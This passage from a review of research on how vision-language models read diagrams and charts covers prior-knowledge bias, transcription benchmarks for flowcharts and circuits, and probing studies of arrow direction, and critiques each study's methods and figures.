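Larger tests of this kind mostly use pictures other than diagrams. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, wrote 300 questions and generated three images for each. One question asks for the tall animal with the longest neck, which is a giraffe in one image and an animal such as an elephant or a camel in the others. The researchers also put a misleading statement before each question to strengthen the expected answer.

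Without any image, GPT-4o gave the expected answer to 92.3% of the questions and never gave either of the unexpected ones. With the images, it was right on 91.0% of the expected cases and 66.2% of the unexpected ones, so it was using the images much of the time. People scored over 98% on both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model on the unexpected cases, at 70.0%. The 25-point gap between GPT-4o's two scores may overstate its reliance on expectations, because a long-necked elephant could be harder for a model to recognise, and the accuracy scores don't show how many of the wrong answers were "giraffe". Removing the misleading statement lowered GPT-4o's score on the unexpected cases to 56.0% but raised that of LLaVA-1.5-13B, a weaker open model, from 35.3% to 41.5%. Luo and colleagues suggest that a strong model uses the statement to work out what the question is about.

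In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) counted how often models gave the familiar answer. They added a leg to animals and a stripe to logos, and used code to draw flags, chessboards and game boards with one element too many or too few. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unmodified pictures correctly. On the edited set they averaged 17.1% correct, and 75.7% of their answers were the familiar ones. The 17.1% is inflated by yes/no questions about optical illusions, half of them unmodified, on which the models scored 50.9%. On the other six kinds of picture the average was 11.4%.

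These models clearly answered from what they expected, but it is less clear whether they could have answered from the image. A Go board normally has 19 lines in each direction, and a model that can't count the 20 thin lines on an altered board has no better answer than 19. Perfect scores on unmodified boards don't show that the models can count the lines, since recall is enough for those. One part of the test removes outside knowledge by using invented grids in which one cell breaks the pattern. Accuracy was still only 22.4%, and 43.5% of the answers followed the surrounding pattern, so some of the failure doesn't depend on knowing the subject. But when Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds of the pictures, accuracy rose to 38.1% and the share of familiar answers fell to 35.1%. Recognising the subject evidently mattered, though an isolated object may also be easier to count.

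Newer models still fail tests like these. Vo and colleagues report similar results for GPT-5 and Grok-4. In *CounterCount* (2026), the accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on ordinary images to 49.5% on edited ones, while people scored almost perfectly. In most of their errors, the models gave the usual count. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that GPT-5 counted correctly in 15.1% of edited images and gave the usual count in 84.5%. However, GPT-5 was right on 85.1% of edited industrial images, so accuracy on one kind of image doesn't reliably predict accuracy on another.

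Comparing a model's answers on each original picture and its edited version shows most clearly whether the edit changes the answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for 197 pairs from Vo and colleagues' benchmark. A small Qwen model counted correctly in 138 of the originals, and for 131 of those it gave the same number for the edited version.

### Charts with new data

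Tests on charts gave a different result. In *Chartographer*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) converted charts from three benchmarks into code, changed the data and drew ten new versions of each. The code also computed the new answers. When a model had answered a question about the original chart correctly, the researchers checked whether it gave the new answer for the new versions, repeated the old one, or made a new mistake. The table shows the average percentages for nine commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

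| Source of the charts | New answer correct | New mistake | Old answer repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 92.9 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| CharXiv | 72.6 | 21.4 | 6.0 |
| ChartMuseum | 57.9 | 32.7 | 9.4 |

At most about a fifth of the errors repeated the answer to the old chart. Usually the models detected that something had changed but misread it. Even a repeated answer may not come from memory, because the new chart can look much like the old one.

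In the CharXiv row, models did slightly better over all questions on the new versions (61.6%) than on the originals (59.2%). They got 27.4% of the new versions wrong after solving the original, but that figure covers only charts they had solved the first time, some of them by luck, so it does not show an overall loss. On ChartMuseum, overall accuracy did fall, from 56.7% to 44.7%, and GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 55.4%. Charts redrawn with the original data caused no such loss. Still, new data can make a question harder. In one new version, the line peaks in a month that has no label on the axis, so the model has to infer its name.

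Another approach is to leave the relations as they are and hide the names. For *MaterialFigBENCH* (Yoshitake, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026), an expert redrew textbook figures so that, for example, a phase diagram of copper and silver became one of "MA" and "MB". On the 137 problems, accuracy ranged from 32.8% for GPT-4o in ChatGPT to 55.5% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. The researchers report that many correct answers still came from memorised knowledge. They didn't run the same problems with the real names, so the scores don't measure how much the names would have helped.

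### Reversing a single arrow

Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, tested models on UML class diagrams with familiar, arbitrary and reversed arrows. Programmers use these diagrams to plan how the parts of a program relate. Each box names a class, or kind of object, and an arrow with a hollow triangle from "Elephant" to "Mammal" means that Elephant inherits from Mammal, or is a kind of Mammal. Cheng and colleagues reversed the arrow but kept the names, layout and question the same. In another set of diagrams, they replaced the names with initials. They explained the notation in the prompt, told the model to ignore outside knowledge, and let it answer true, false or unknown.

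Reversing the arrow lowered the accuracy of eight open models by an average of 33.5 points. Some of those models couldn't read the arrows even without the reversal. InternVL3.5-4B scored 12.4% with initials, so its errors on reversed diagrams aren't evidence that it preferred known facts. The table gives the percent accuracy of four models that could read the arrows, tested on inheritance arrows at the original image size.

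| Model | Familiar | Initials | Reversed | Three classes, all reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5 | 99.0 | 76.8 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.5 | 98.6 | 49.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 99.2 | 97.4 | 79.1 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.7 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 70.3 |

Qwen3-32B read nearly every arrow correctly when the diagram used initials, but got half wrong when it used names that suggested the opposite relation. Each wrong answer was either the one prior knowledge suggests or "unknown", and the scores don't separate the two. This is still the best evidence in these tests that a model can read a drawn relation and answer from prior knowledge anyway. It fits the finding in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) that models encode arrows internally even when their answers are wrong.

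The design doesn't rule out the possibility that models answer from position alone. Cheng and colleagues made the diagrams with initials from the familiar versions, so those arrows all run in the usual direction. If the parent class usually sits at the top, a model that relied on position could do well with initials and badly with reversed arrows without using any knowledge of elephants. Testing reversed diagrams with initials would show whether position or prior knowledge explains the results.

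On diagrams with a single inheritance arrow, GPT-5.4 was almost as accurate when the relation was reversed as when it was familiar. Across all four types of relation, it averaged 90.7% on familiar diagrams and 91.1% on reversed ones, though the familiar score is low partly because the model misread many familiar composition arrows, which join a whole to its parts. None of these works tested the newer models OpenAI has since released.

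Even GPT-5.4 fell to 70.3% on inheritance when the diagrams had three classes and every arrow was reversed. Cheng and colleagues interpret the losses on three-class diagrams as a return of the bias. But they tested no three-class diagrams in which all the arrows were familiar, so the extra box and arrow may account for some of the loss. GPT-5.4 recovered to 93.0% when the researchers doubled the image's width and height, so size mattered too. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because at the original size GPT-5.4 scored 96.3% on three-class diagrams with one familiar and one reversed arrow.

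Poor legibility may well make models rely more on prior knowledge. *Believing Is Seeing* found that the answers of eleven open models depended on both the clarity of the image and the strength of the model's prior for a particular answer. Blurring the image reduced its influence whether that prior was weak or strong. If the same holds for diagrams, a model is most likely to miss an unusual connection in a dense drawing with small arrowheads, and it will report the usual connection instead.

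## Tests that turn the diagram into written structure

A question about a diagram nearly always reveals part of what the diagram shows. From "What eats the rabbit?", a model can infer that the drawing contains a rabbit and that something eats it. To avoid such hints, a tester can ask the model to transcribe the whole diagram, by listing every arrow in a flowchart or writing out the netlist of a circuit. The instruction is the same for every drawing, so its wording contains no clues about a particular one, and the model has no answer options to choose from.

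Each of the five boxes can point to any of the other four, so there are 20 possible arrows and 15,504 ways to choose five of them. A random guess is therefore very unlikely to get all five right. Prior knowledge can help a little. A model may guess that "Submit form" comes before "Review form", but the names alone don't show whether a rejected form goes back to the applicant or into an archive.

### Scoring a transcription

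Suppose a flowchart has five arrows: Request → Review, Review → Approve, Review → Reject, Approve → Notify and Reject → Notify. The strictest score is an exact match, which a transcription earns only if it has the same boxes and the same arrows as the source structure. Edge F1 gives partial credit. If a transcription lists p arrows, the source has s arrows, and c arrows appear in both, then

F1 = 2c / (p + s).

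| Transcription | Correct arrows | Edge F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all five arrows | 5 of 5 listed | 1.00 | Yes |
| Leaves out Reject → Notify | 4 of 4 listed | 0.89 | No |
| Reverses Reject → Notify | 4 of 5 listed | 0.80 | No |
| Lists all 20 possible arrows | 5 of 20 listed | 0.40 | No |

A reversed arrow lowers the score more than a missing one because it counts as both a missing arrow and a wrong one. The last row shows that a model can score well above zero without reading any arrows.

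Neither score measures how a mistake affects the answer to a particular question. A transcription that omits Reject → Notify still leads to the right answer to "What follows Review?" but leads to the wrong answer to "What follows Reject?"

### Nearly all the elements, fewer of the connections

*Knossos and Ariadne* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a transcription benchmark called Knossos. A program first generates the connections between elements and then draws the diagram, so the source structure is known exactly. The benchmark has 19,200 diagrams of six kinds, 1,200 of them for testing. The average diagram has about 13 elements and 23 connections.

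Recent models found nearly all the elements. Their F1 scores for elements were 97.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 96.8% for GPT-5.6, and 95.2% for the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B. They did worse on connections, as the edge F1 scores show (in percent). Ariadne is Qwen3-VL-8B after training on the other 18,000 diagrams.

| Kind of diagram | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Ariadne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
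| Food webs | 61.9 | 54.7 | 27.5 | 87.2 |
| Computer networks | 91.0 | 51.1 | 47.0 | 93.5 |
| Workflows | 80.5 | 85.6 | 59.9 | 95.5 |
| Natural processes | 89.6 | 96.5 | 49.5 | 97.8 |
| Circuits | 77.0 | 56.9 | 31.6 | 86.4 |
| Map routes | 86.6 | 77.5 | 61.1 | 89.3 |
| Average | 81.1 | 70.4 | 46.1 | 91.6 |

A model that listed every possible connection in an average-sized diagram would score about 26%, so Qwen3-VL-8B's 46.1% is less impressive than it looks. GPT-5.6 clearly read most of the connections.

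GPT-5.6 did worst on food webs, even though prior knowledge should help most there because most of the arrows follow plausible feeding relationships. Foxes eat rabbits, mice and squirrels, but a given food web may show only one of those arrows, and a model has to use the drawing to tell which. A complete transcription is therefore much harder to produce from memory than the answer to a single question about a predator.

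The scoring method could explain some of the 40-point difference between Claude Opus 5, which scored 51.1% on computer networks, and GPT-5.6. Most links in those diagrams have no arrowheads, and the scoring treats each of these links as two arrows, one in each direction. A model that read every link correctly but listed each one only once would score 67%.

GPT-5.6's score fell from 94.4% on simple diagrams to 76.8% on difficult ones, which have more elements, connections and crossing lines. All the images are only 900 by 630 pixels, so some of the lines may be hard for anyone to follow. Guo and colleagues inspected sample batches themselves but used GPT-4o to screen the full set, and it rejected 23 of 19,223 diagrams. GPT-4o scored 41.2% on the connections, so its screening is weak evidence that a person could trace every line.

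Ariadne first lists the diagram's elements, then goes through them about three at a time to find the connections that start from each. This procedure alone raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score only from 46.1% to 49.3%, and it lowered GPT-5.6's by 4 points. Training mattered most. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 80.0% when trained to write out the whole diagram at once, and 91.6% with training and the two-step procedure together.

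Ariadne scored lower on diagrams from outside Knossos. *TopoAgent* (2026) introduced a set of 180 diagrams with human-verified graphs, and Guo and colleagues used 162 of them. Ariadne scored 68.6% on the diagrams from the web and 53.2% on the network diagrams, compared with 80.3% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6. When the researchers supplied the correct list of elements, Ariadne's average rose from 60.9% to 78.2%. Missed elements therefore caused many of its errors, but many others remained even with the correct list.

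### Wires that cross and wires that join

The circuits in Knossos are mostly pictures of parts joined by lines, with a legend for the line types. Engineers' schematics are easier to misread, because one wire can join many components, and two wires that cross on the page are usually connected only if there is a dot at the crossing. A netlist records the connections by numbering each electrical node and listing the nodes that each component touches. For the two circuits with a 12-volt battery, it looks like this:

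| Component | Nodes in series | Nodes in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 12-volt battery | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 4-ohm resistor | 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 |
| 8-ohm resistor | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

If a model mistakes a crossing for a junction, it merges two nodes. Suppose it merges nodes 1 and 2 in the series circuit. Both ends of the 4-ohm resistor are then on the same node, so no current flows through it, and the 8-ohm resistor gets the full 12 volts. Even with correct arithmetic, the model would answer 0 amperes instead of 1.

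Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CAD*, found that this was a common error, along with miscounting transistors in parallel. They gave four vision-language models 122 visually noisy schematics and asked for the type of circuit and its connections. For comparison, they ran Image2Net, a specialised program that detects components and then traces the wires pixel by pixel. They scored the connections with

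S = 1 / log₁₀(10 + K),

where K is the cost of the edits needed to turn the model's graph into the correct one, roughly the number of edits. A perfect graph scores 1, a graph that is ten edits away scores 0.77, and one that is 90 edits away still scores 0.5. Because the formula compresses large errors so much, the last column of the table converts each average score back into edits. The true averages are probably higher, since averaging the scores before converting them gives less weight to the worst graphs.

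| System | Circuit type correct | Connectivity score | Equivalent edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9% | 0.660 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.2% | 0.610 | 34 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.5% | 0.592 | 39 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.2% | 0.575 | 45 |
| Image2Net | 68.9% | 0.812 | 7 |

Even a blank answer would score 0.56 on a circuit whose graph has 20 nodes and 30 connections, about the same as Qwen3-VL-235B's average. Without the sizes of the 122 circuits, it is hard to tell how much of the wiring the models recovered. The comparison with Image2Net is also uneven because Pan and colleagues trained its component detector on 2,268 schematics, although from different families of circuit.

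Gemini 3 Flash named almost every circuit correctly but got many of the connections wrong. If it had been asked only what kind of circuit each schematic showed, it would have seemed to read schematics well. It could presumably recognise an amplifier from its general appearance, without tracing the connections.

*Circuit-MLLM* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models read schematics without requiring a full netlist. Its benchmark, Circuit-MLLM-Bench, has 5,000 questions on 1,000 schematics, divided equally among five tasks. One task is to judge whether a stated connection is right, and another is to identify everything connected to a given component. The other three are to count all the components, count those of a given type, and identify the type of a particular component.

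GPT-5.1 identified the type of component 96.5% of the time but scored only 61.1% on judging connections. The other general-purpose models scored between 55.9% and 60.4% on that task. If each question has two possible answers, these scores are close to chance.

The choice of score matters a lot when models are asked to list everything connected to a component. GPT-5.1 had an average F1 of 76.1%, but its list was completely correct for only 30.2% of the questions. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 82.5% on easy questions to 73.8% on hard ones, while its share of completely correct lists fell from 62.6% to 13.4%. Simulating the circuit requires a completely correct list. The best general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-32B, produced one for 42.9% of the questions, but Deng and colleagues had also used it for a first check of the questions, which may have favoured it.

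When GPT-4o could crop out the relevant region of the schematic and look at it again, enlarged, its accuracy on easy connection judgments fell from 78.0% to 68.4%. Deng and colleagues suggest that this happened because the crops cut through wires, which is plausible. The size of the drop is doubtful, though, because the uncropped scores imply an overall accuracy of about 66% for GPT-4o, while the paper's main results give 58.5%.

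Training helped on this benchmark too. Deng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples, and it gave a perfect list for 57.3% of the questions, compared with 15.2% for the model it was built from. The training examples came from other schematics in the same collections, so the model could score lower on unfamiliar drawings.

### A caption in place of the figure

A transcription score measures how well a model writes down a diagram, but not how much its transcription mistakes affect its answers. To test that, researchers can replace the image with a written version of the diagram.

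The simplest written version of a diagram is a caption. In *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared how eight open models did on nine benchmarks when given the image and when given a caption written by another model, InternVL3-14B. In about a third of the model-benchmark pairs, the model did at least as well with the caption as with the image. None of the benchmarks specialises in circuits or flowcharts.

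Models can score as well with a caption as with the image for two different reasons. On MMMU, the university-level benchmark, the eight models averaged 46.5% with the image and 42.7% with nothing in its place, so the image added little for a caption to replace. On SPARKLE-Basic, which has questions about labelled points in simple scenes, they averaged 56.5% with the image and 20.9% without it. They scored slightly higher there with captions than with images, so the captions must have contained most of the information the models could use.

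A caption can also give a model more than it gets from the image. On MMMU, the 30-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 scored 45.3% with the image. The ratios that Fu and colleagues report imply about 48% with no image and 57% with the caption. The captions came from a model that was better at this benchmark, so the higher score with captions doesn't show that InternVL3.5 could have extracted the same facts.

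When a model does worse with a caption than with the image, the cause is harder to find, because accuracy alone can't distinguish a wrong caption from a model that failed to use a correct one. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, a small yellow cube is partly hidden behind another object. The caption describes it as looking "cylindrical or rounded", and the model follows the caption and answers that it is a cylinder.

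### The image, a transcription and the source

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Text Replace Vision?*, distinguished these cases by adding a written version known to be complete, the source structure. They asked the same model each question with three inputs: the image, a transcription of the image, and the source structure. The model, the open Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, also wrote the transcriptions. It did so without seeing the questions, so it could not answer them in the transcriptions, as was possible with the descriptions in *DISSECT*.

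The diagrams came from FlowGen (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a program that generates flowcharts with a chosen number of boxes, amount of branching and share of unlabelled arrows. It takes the names of the boxes from lists for 120 subject areas, and the connections between them often make little sense. In one insurance chart, for example, "Property Damage Assessment" automates "Legal Review of Claims". Knowledge of the subject is therefore little help in answering the questions, as with the diagrams with arbitrary arrows used in tests of prior knowledge.

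Zhang and colleagues used 240 of these charts and wrote three questions for each. The questions ask which boxes lead into a given box, which boxes it leads to, what relation connects two boxes, or how many arrows are on the shortest path between them.

| Input | Correct answers out of 720 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 196 to 207 | 27.2–28.8% |
| Transcription | 164 | 22.8% |
| Transcription after retries | 169 | 23.5% |
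| Source structure | 627 | 87.1% |

The first row is a range because the researchers had to reject 11 responses and don't know whether they would have been right.

Zhang and colleagues used retries to check whether the model's wrong answers came mainly from invalid transcriptions. The model had at most 1,024 tokens for each transcription, and 44 of the 240 were invalid, for example because they broke off in the middle. All 132 questions about those charts counted as wrong. The researchers let the model try again with limits of 2,048 and then 8,192 tokens, followed by an automatic clean-up and one last attempt if necessary. This produced valid transcriptions for 42 more charts, but the model answered only five of the 126 questions about them correctly, so the format was not the main problem. The researchers did not redo the transcriptions that were already valid, and a higher token limit might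 have improved some of those.

Accuracy depended strongly on the size of the chart (in percent).

| Number of boxes | Charts | Transcription | After retries | Source structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 49 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 94.6 |
| 11 to 20 | 137 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 85.2 |
| 21 to 40 | 54 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 85.2 |

The gap between the transcription and the source structure grew from 39 points to 85. Invalid transcriptions partly explain the zero on the largest charts, since 35 of the 54 had one at first. But even after the retries, the model answered only three of the 162 questions about those 54 charts correctly. With the source structure, it did almost as well on large charts as on small ones, so the questions had not become much harder, and the problem was getting the structure out of the image.

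### Answers that were not in the picture

The comparison has a serious flaw, which Zhang and colleagues found after the test and reported. Of the 205 questions about the relation between two boxes, 124 have "connectedTo" as the correct answer. FlowGen's data uses that name for an ordinary link, and the links the researchers checked had no label in the image. Another 18 have the answer "partOf", which can mean that one box is drawn inside another.

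The model answered 123 of the 124 questions correctly when given the source structure, which includes the word "connectedTo", and none when given the image or a transcription. Nobody could read that word from the unlabelled arrow in the drawing, so these failures were not caused by misreading it.

Without those 124 questions, accuracy is 84.6% with the source structure, 27.5% with the transcription and 33–35% with the image. The gap between source structure and transcription shrinks from 64 points to 57, so the flaw explains only a small part of the gap. Some of the remaining relation questions may have the same problem, since the researchers did not check every label against its image.

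The questions about neighbouring boxes are better evidence, because their answers are names printed in the chart. On questions about which boxes lead into a given box, accuracy was 86.0% with the source structure and 25.3% with the transcription. On questions about which boxes the given box leads to, accuracy was 94.6% and 23.5%.

Even these questions slightly favour the source structure. Its data may record a box drawn inside another as a connection, although no arrow joins them. Spelling differences also affect the results. In the insurance chart, the source calls one box "Third_Party Administrator Liaison", while the transcription has "Third-Party", with a hyphen. The scoring treats these as two different boxes and gives the transcription an edge F1 of 0.667. By the printed lists, the transcription has seven of the eight arrows right and no wrong ones, which should give 0.93. An answer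 with the hyphen would also count as wrong.

The two kinds of text also differ in format. The source structure names both boxes for each connection, while the transcriptions often give only codes such as "node_4", which the model has to look up. This extra step could lower accuracy somewhat.

Nested boxes, hyphens and codes are still unlikely to account for gaps of 61 and 71 points. Most questions don't involve a name with a hyphen, and the source structure kept a large advantage when Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit for incomplete lists of neighbours. Most of the gap most likely arose because the model failed to extract the arrows from the image, since it could answer the same questions when it had the arrows in writing. A model can therefore answer a diagram question wrongly because it failed to extract the structure, even when its reasoning is sound.

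However, these questions require very simple reasoning. To find what "Underwriting" leads to, the model only has to find the lines that start with "Underwriting". Shortest-path questions require more reasoning, and the model scored only 66.7% on them even with the source structure. Both reading and reasoning cause errors on those questions.

### One wrong arrow

In the insurance chart, the transcription left out only the arrow from "Underwriting" to "Legal Review of Claims". The question was which boxes "Underwriting" leads to, so the answer was wrong. The transcription of a chart about a library had more errors. It reversed at least two of the eight arrows, but neither led into the box that the question was about, and the answer was right.

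Zhang and colleagues tested this more systematically with up to 60 other charts. They gave the model the source structure with one arrow reversed, deleted or redirected. When the edited arrow was relevant to the question, the model gave the original answer 0% to 3.5% of the time. When they edited an irrelevant arrow in the same way, it gave the original answer 92.4% to 93.9% of the time.

The very low scores follow largely from the design. The relevant edits were chosen to change the correct answer, but the scoring still used the original one, so a model that followed the edited text should score close to zero. The experiment does show that the model wasn't guessing from the names of the boxes or remembering the chart, since it would then often have given the original answer despite the edit.

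The edits don't show how often real transcriptions contain an error that matters. To study this, Zhang and colleagues checked which property of a transcription best predicted a correct answer. An exact match on the part relevant to the question predicted this better than an exact match on the whole chart, with a mean squared error of 0.115 compared with 0.141. Restricting edge F1 to the relevant part brought no clear improvement. A high average transcription score is therefore an uncertain guide to how well a model will answer questions.

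### Where the source structure made no difference

The same model had almost no trouble with two other kinds of diagram. Zhang and colleagues generated 406 flowcharts of small computer programs and 135 circuits of logic gates. For each program, the model is given starting values, such as x = −3 and y = 1, and has to find the value of y at the end. For each circuit, it has to determine whether the output is 0 or 1. The table shows accuracy in percent.

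| Input | Program flowcharts | Logic circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| Transcription | 27.3 | 85.2 |
| Transcription after retries | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Source structure | 99.8 | 94.1 |

Here the retries fixed nearly everything, so the program flowcharts scored low on the first transcription because of invalid output rather than misread arrows. Without the retry test, the two sets of flowcharts would have looked similar, since their transcription scores were 23% and 27%.

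These results are also strong evidence that the models used the image. A question that gives only the starting values of x and y contains no information about the program, and a model is unlikely to guess the final number. A model that answers correctly must have read the instructions in the boxes, and when there are several branches, it would rarely reach the right number without following the arrows. The claim that vision-language models can't read topology is therefore too broad.

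It is unclear why the model did so much better on the program flowcharts than on FlowGen's charts. Size alone can't be the reason, since 270 of the program flowcharts have 20 to 40 boxes. One possible reason is that a program with given starting values takes only one branch at each decision, so misreading an arrow on another branch doesn't affect the answer. A question about a box's neighbours, however, requires reading every arrow at that box. FlowGen's charts may also be harder to read. One has 38 connections among 18 boxes, and the model's transcription of it included a link to a container that is not in the source structure. *FlowGen* reports that current models struggle with complex structures and varied drawing styles.

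On QZhou, a public set of Chinese flowcharts, the source structure gave no advantage. Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 200 of the charts and their 600 accompanying questions. It scored 69.8% with the image, 67.7% with the source structure and 71.0% with a transcription of up to 2,048 tokens. Errors in the source structure don't seem to be the reason, since reviewers found no important mismatch in the 29 charts they could judge.

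The type of question may explain the result. Half of the QZhou questions concern the chart as a whole, such as how many boxes it has, and the model did worse on these with the source structure than with the image. Counting boxes in a picture may be easier than counting them in a long list of connections, where each name can appear several times. The model also had only 512 tokens for its answer, compared with 8,192 in the main test, which may not have been enough to work through a list.

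The size of the gap on FlowGen's charts may be specific to the models tested. They all belong to the Qwen3.5 family, and Zhang and colleagues switched off their built-in reasoning mode. In *DISSECT*, a similar mode recovered part of what one open model had lost by answering directly from the image. GPT-5.6's results on Knossos also suggest that stronger models would extract much more from the same charts.

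Comparing the three inputs also does not show where in the model an arrow was lost. The visual encoder may have failed to register it, or the encoder's output may have contained the arrow and the language model may have failed to write it down.

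## Probing, disabling and retraining parts of the model

To find out where an open model loses information about an arrow in a diagram, researchers can search for that information in the activations, the vectors the model computes between the image and the answer. They can also overwrite some activations, or retrain one part of the model and leave the rest unchanged.

### Finding an arrow in the activations

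Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers the direction of the arrow between two shapes, A and B. The researcher draws a few hundred diagrams, half with an arrow from A to B and half with one from B to A, and varies everything else at random. The model processes each diagram, and the researcher records the activation h at one layer and one position, such as the patch that shows the arrowhead. A linear probe then computes a weighted sum,

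z = w · h + b,

and reads the arrow as A to B if z is above zero and as B to A if it is below. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b on some of the diagrams, while the model itself stays fixed. The probe's accuracy on the remaining diagrams shows how well a weighted sum can recover the direction from h. The chance level is 50%.

A high score means that the activation contains the direction in a simple form, but the model may not use it. The probe learned what to look for from labelled examples, and the model's later layers may never have learned the same thing. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which probes a model for workers and excavators in pictures of construction sites, therefore uses interventions to test separately whether the model uses the information. A low score is also inconclusive, because the direction may be present in a form that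 the probe's weighted sum can't extract.

A causal intervention changes activations while the model is running and checks whether the answer changes. For example, a researcher could take two diagrams that differ only in the direction of the arrow between A and B, save the activations around the arrow while running the model on the first, and substitute them during the run on the second. If the model now gives the answer for the first diagram, those activations carried the direction and the model used them. A cruder intervention overwrites activations with an average, which should lower accuracy if the model needed them. Both methods require a model that can already answer the question, because an intervention can't lower the accuracy of a model that is only guessing.

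### Arrows in Qwen3-VL

Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Nodes Are Early, Edges Are Late* and its revised version, *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, mainly on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. Their diagrams have five shapes marked with letters and joined at random, so prior knowledge doesn't help. The revised version also reports the results of training the model on such diagrams. The table shows accuracy in percent.

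| Question | Chance level | Before training | Language model trained | Encoder trained too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is A? | 12.5 | 95.5 | 99.0 | 93.5 |
| What shape is A? | 20.0 | 78.4 | 86.8 | 85.0 |
| Are A and B connected? | 50.0 | 81.2 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| Which way does the connection run? | 50.0 | 53.9 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| Is there a path from A to B? | 50.0 | 55.9 | 59.1 | 68.0 |

Before training, the model could usually tell that two shapes were connected but could rarely tell which way the arrow pointed. Three other open models scored between 49.5% and 50.0% on direction. Hou and colleagues had already found that models answered questions about relations poorly, but their questions did not test direction.

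The probes could read colour and shape from patches near A. They had much more trouble reading direction from the patches, but could read it in the language model, at the words of the question that name A and B. For paths, which run through a third shape, the probes improved only a little there. The encoder may still have carried the direction of each arrow. It never receives the question, so it can't single out the relevant arrow from several, whereas the language model can do so once the question names the arrow's ends.

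Probes can also take shortcuts. In early trials, a probe for the colour of A scored 100% at some patches by outputting whatever colour the patch showed, without identifying the shape as A. Yoshida and colleagues fixed this by adding diagrams with no A, for which the probe had to report that A was missing.

However, the researchers set a low bar by counting a signal as readable whenever the probe's accuracy is above chance. They also report the best position for each layer, and the best of many noisy scores tends to beat chance even without a signal. Each layout has 200 test diagrams for direction, so the accuracy of a probe that guesses has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. With 100 independent positions, the best one would score about 59% on average. Averaging over several layouts doesn't remove this inflation, because the researchers pick the best position separately for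 each layout. The inflation is probably smaller in practice, since neighbouring patches are not independent and a probe loses points whenever it answers "missing". The sharp rise at the words that name A and B is more convincing, because random variation would not be concentrated at those words.

### What overwriting can show

Yoshida and colleagues took the positions in the encoder's output where a probe had beaten chance and overwrote them with the average of the other positions. As a control, they overwrote the same number of random positions. These results, in percent, come from the first version of the paper, where the accuracies before any overwriting were somewhat different.

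| Question | No change | Informative positions overwritten | Random positions overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of A | 91.4 | 11.7 | 83.4 |
| Shape of A | 76.6 | 20.4 | 73.6 |
| Colour of the connection | 57.3 | 32.1 | 53.8 |
| Whether A and B are connected | 69.6 | 69.4 | 68.6 |
| Direction of the connection | 49.3 | 48.8 | 50.3 |

Accuracy on the colour and shape of A fell to about the chance level, so the model relied on those positions. But overwriting them removes everything they contain, including the letter that identifies A, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the pattern the probe found. The control is also weak, because random positions probably fall mostly on blank background. Overwriting the positions around a different shape would be a fairer comparison.

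The researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't show whether the model uses direction signals, because its answers about direction were already at chance. They also overwrote only 0.6% of positions for this question, all in the encoder's output, whereas direction was easiest to read at the words of the question. Repeating the experiment on the trained model, which gets 70.8% of directions right, would be more informative.

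The model scored well above chance when asked whether A and B are connected, and overwriting the positions where the probe succeeded made no difference to its answers. It must have used information stored elsewhere, or in a form the probe couldn't detect. The revised version attributes the lack of change to accuracy that was already close to chance, but Qwen3-VL-8B scored 81.2% on this question in that version.

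### The same test on flowcharts

Yoshida and colleagues repeated the probing on flowcharts adapted from the FlowVQA question set, using the boxes "Return True" and "End" in place of A and B. This time the probes could detect direction in the encoder. At the words of the question, the signal was strong only in the middle layers and had faded by the last one. The researchers take this as a sign that the signal was not passed on.

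That interpretation is uncertain. A language model's last layer at a word in the question mainly serves to predict the next word. Information about an arrow's direction may already have moved to the position where the answer forms, and the probes covered only the question. In the encoder, a probe may have read the direction from the positions of the boxes. Mermaid, the program that drew the flowcharts, normally places a box below the boxes that lead to it, so reversing an arrow could move the boxes. All the flowcharts used to test direction were also variations on a single original.

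### Training without new vision

The training results are better evidence than the probes that the encoder passes on some information about direction. Yoshida and colleagues trained on 4,900 questions, only 200 of them about direction, using LoRA, a method that adds a small number of trainable weights to an existing model. With the encoder frozen, accuracy on direction rose from 53.9% to 70.8%. The answers could not be inferred from the question text, so the language model must have used information about direction in the encoder's output.

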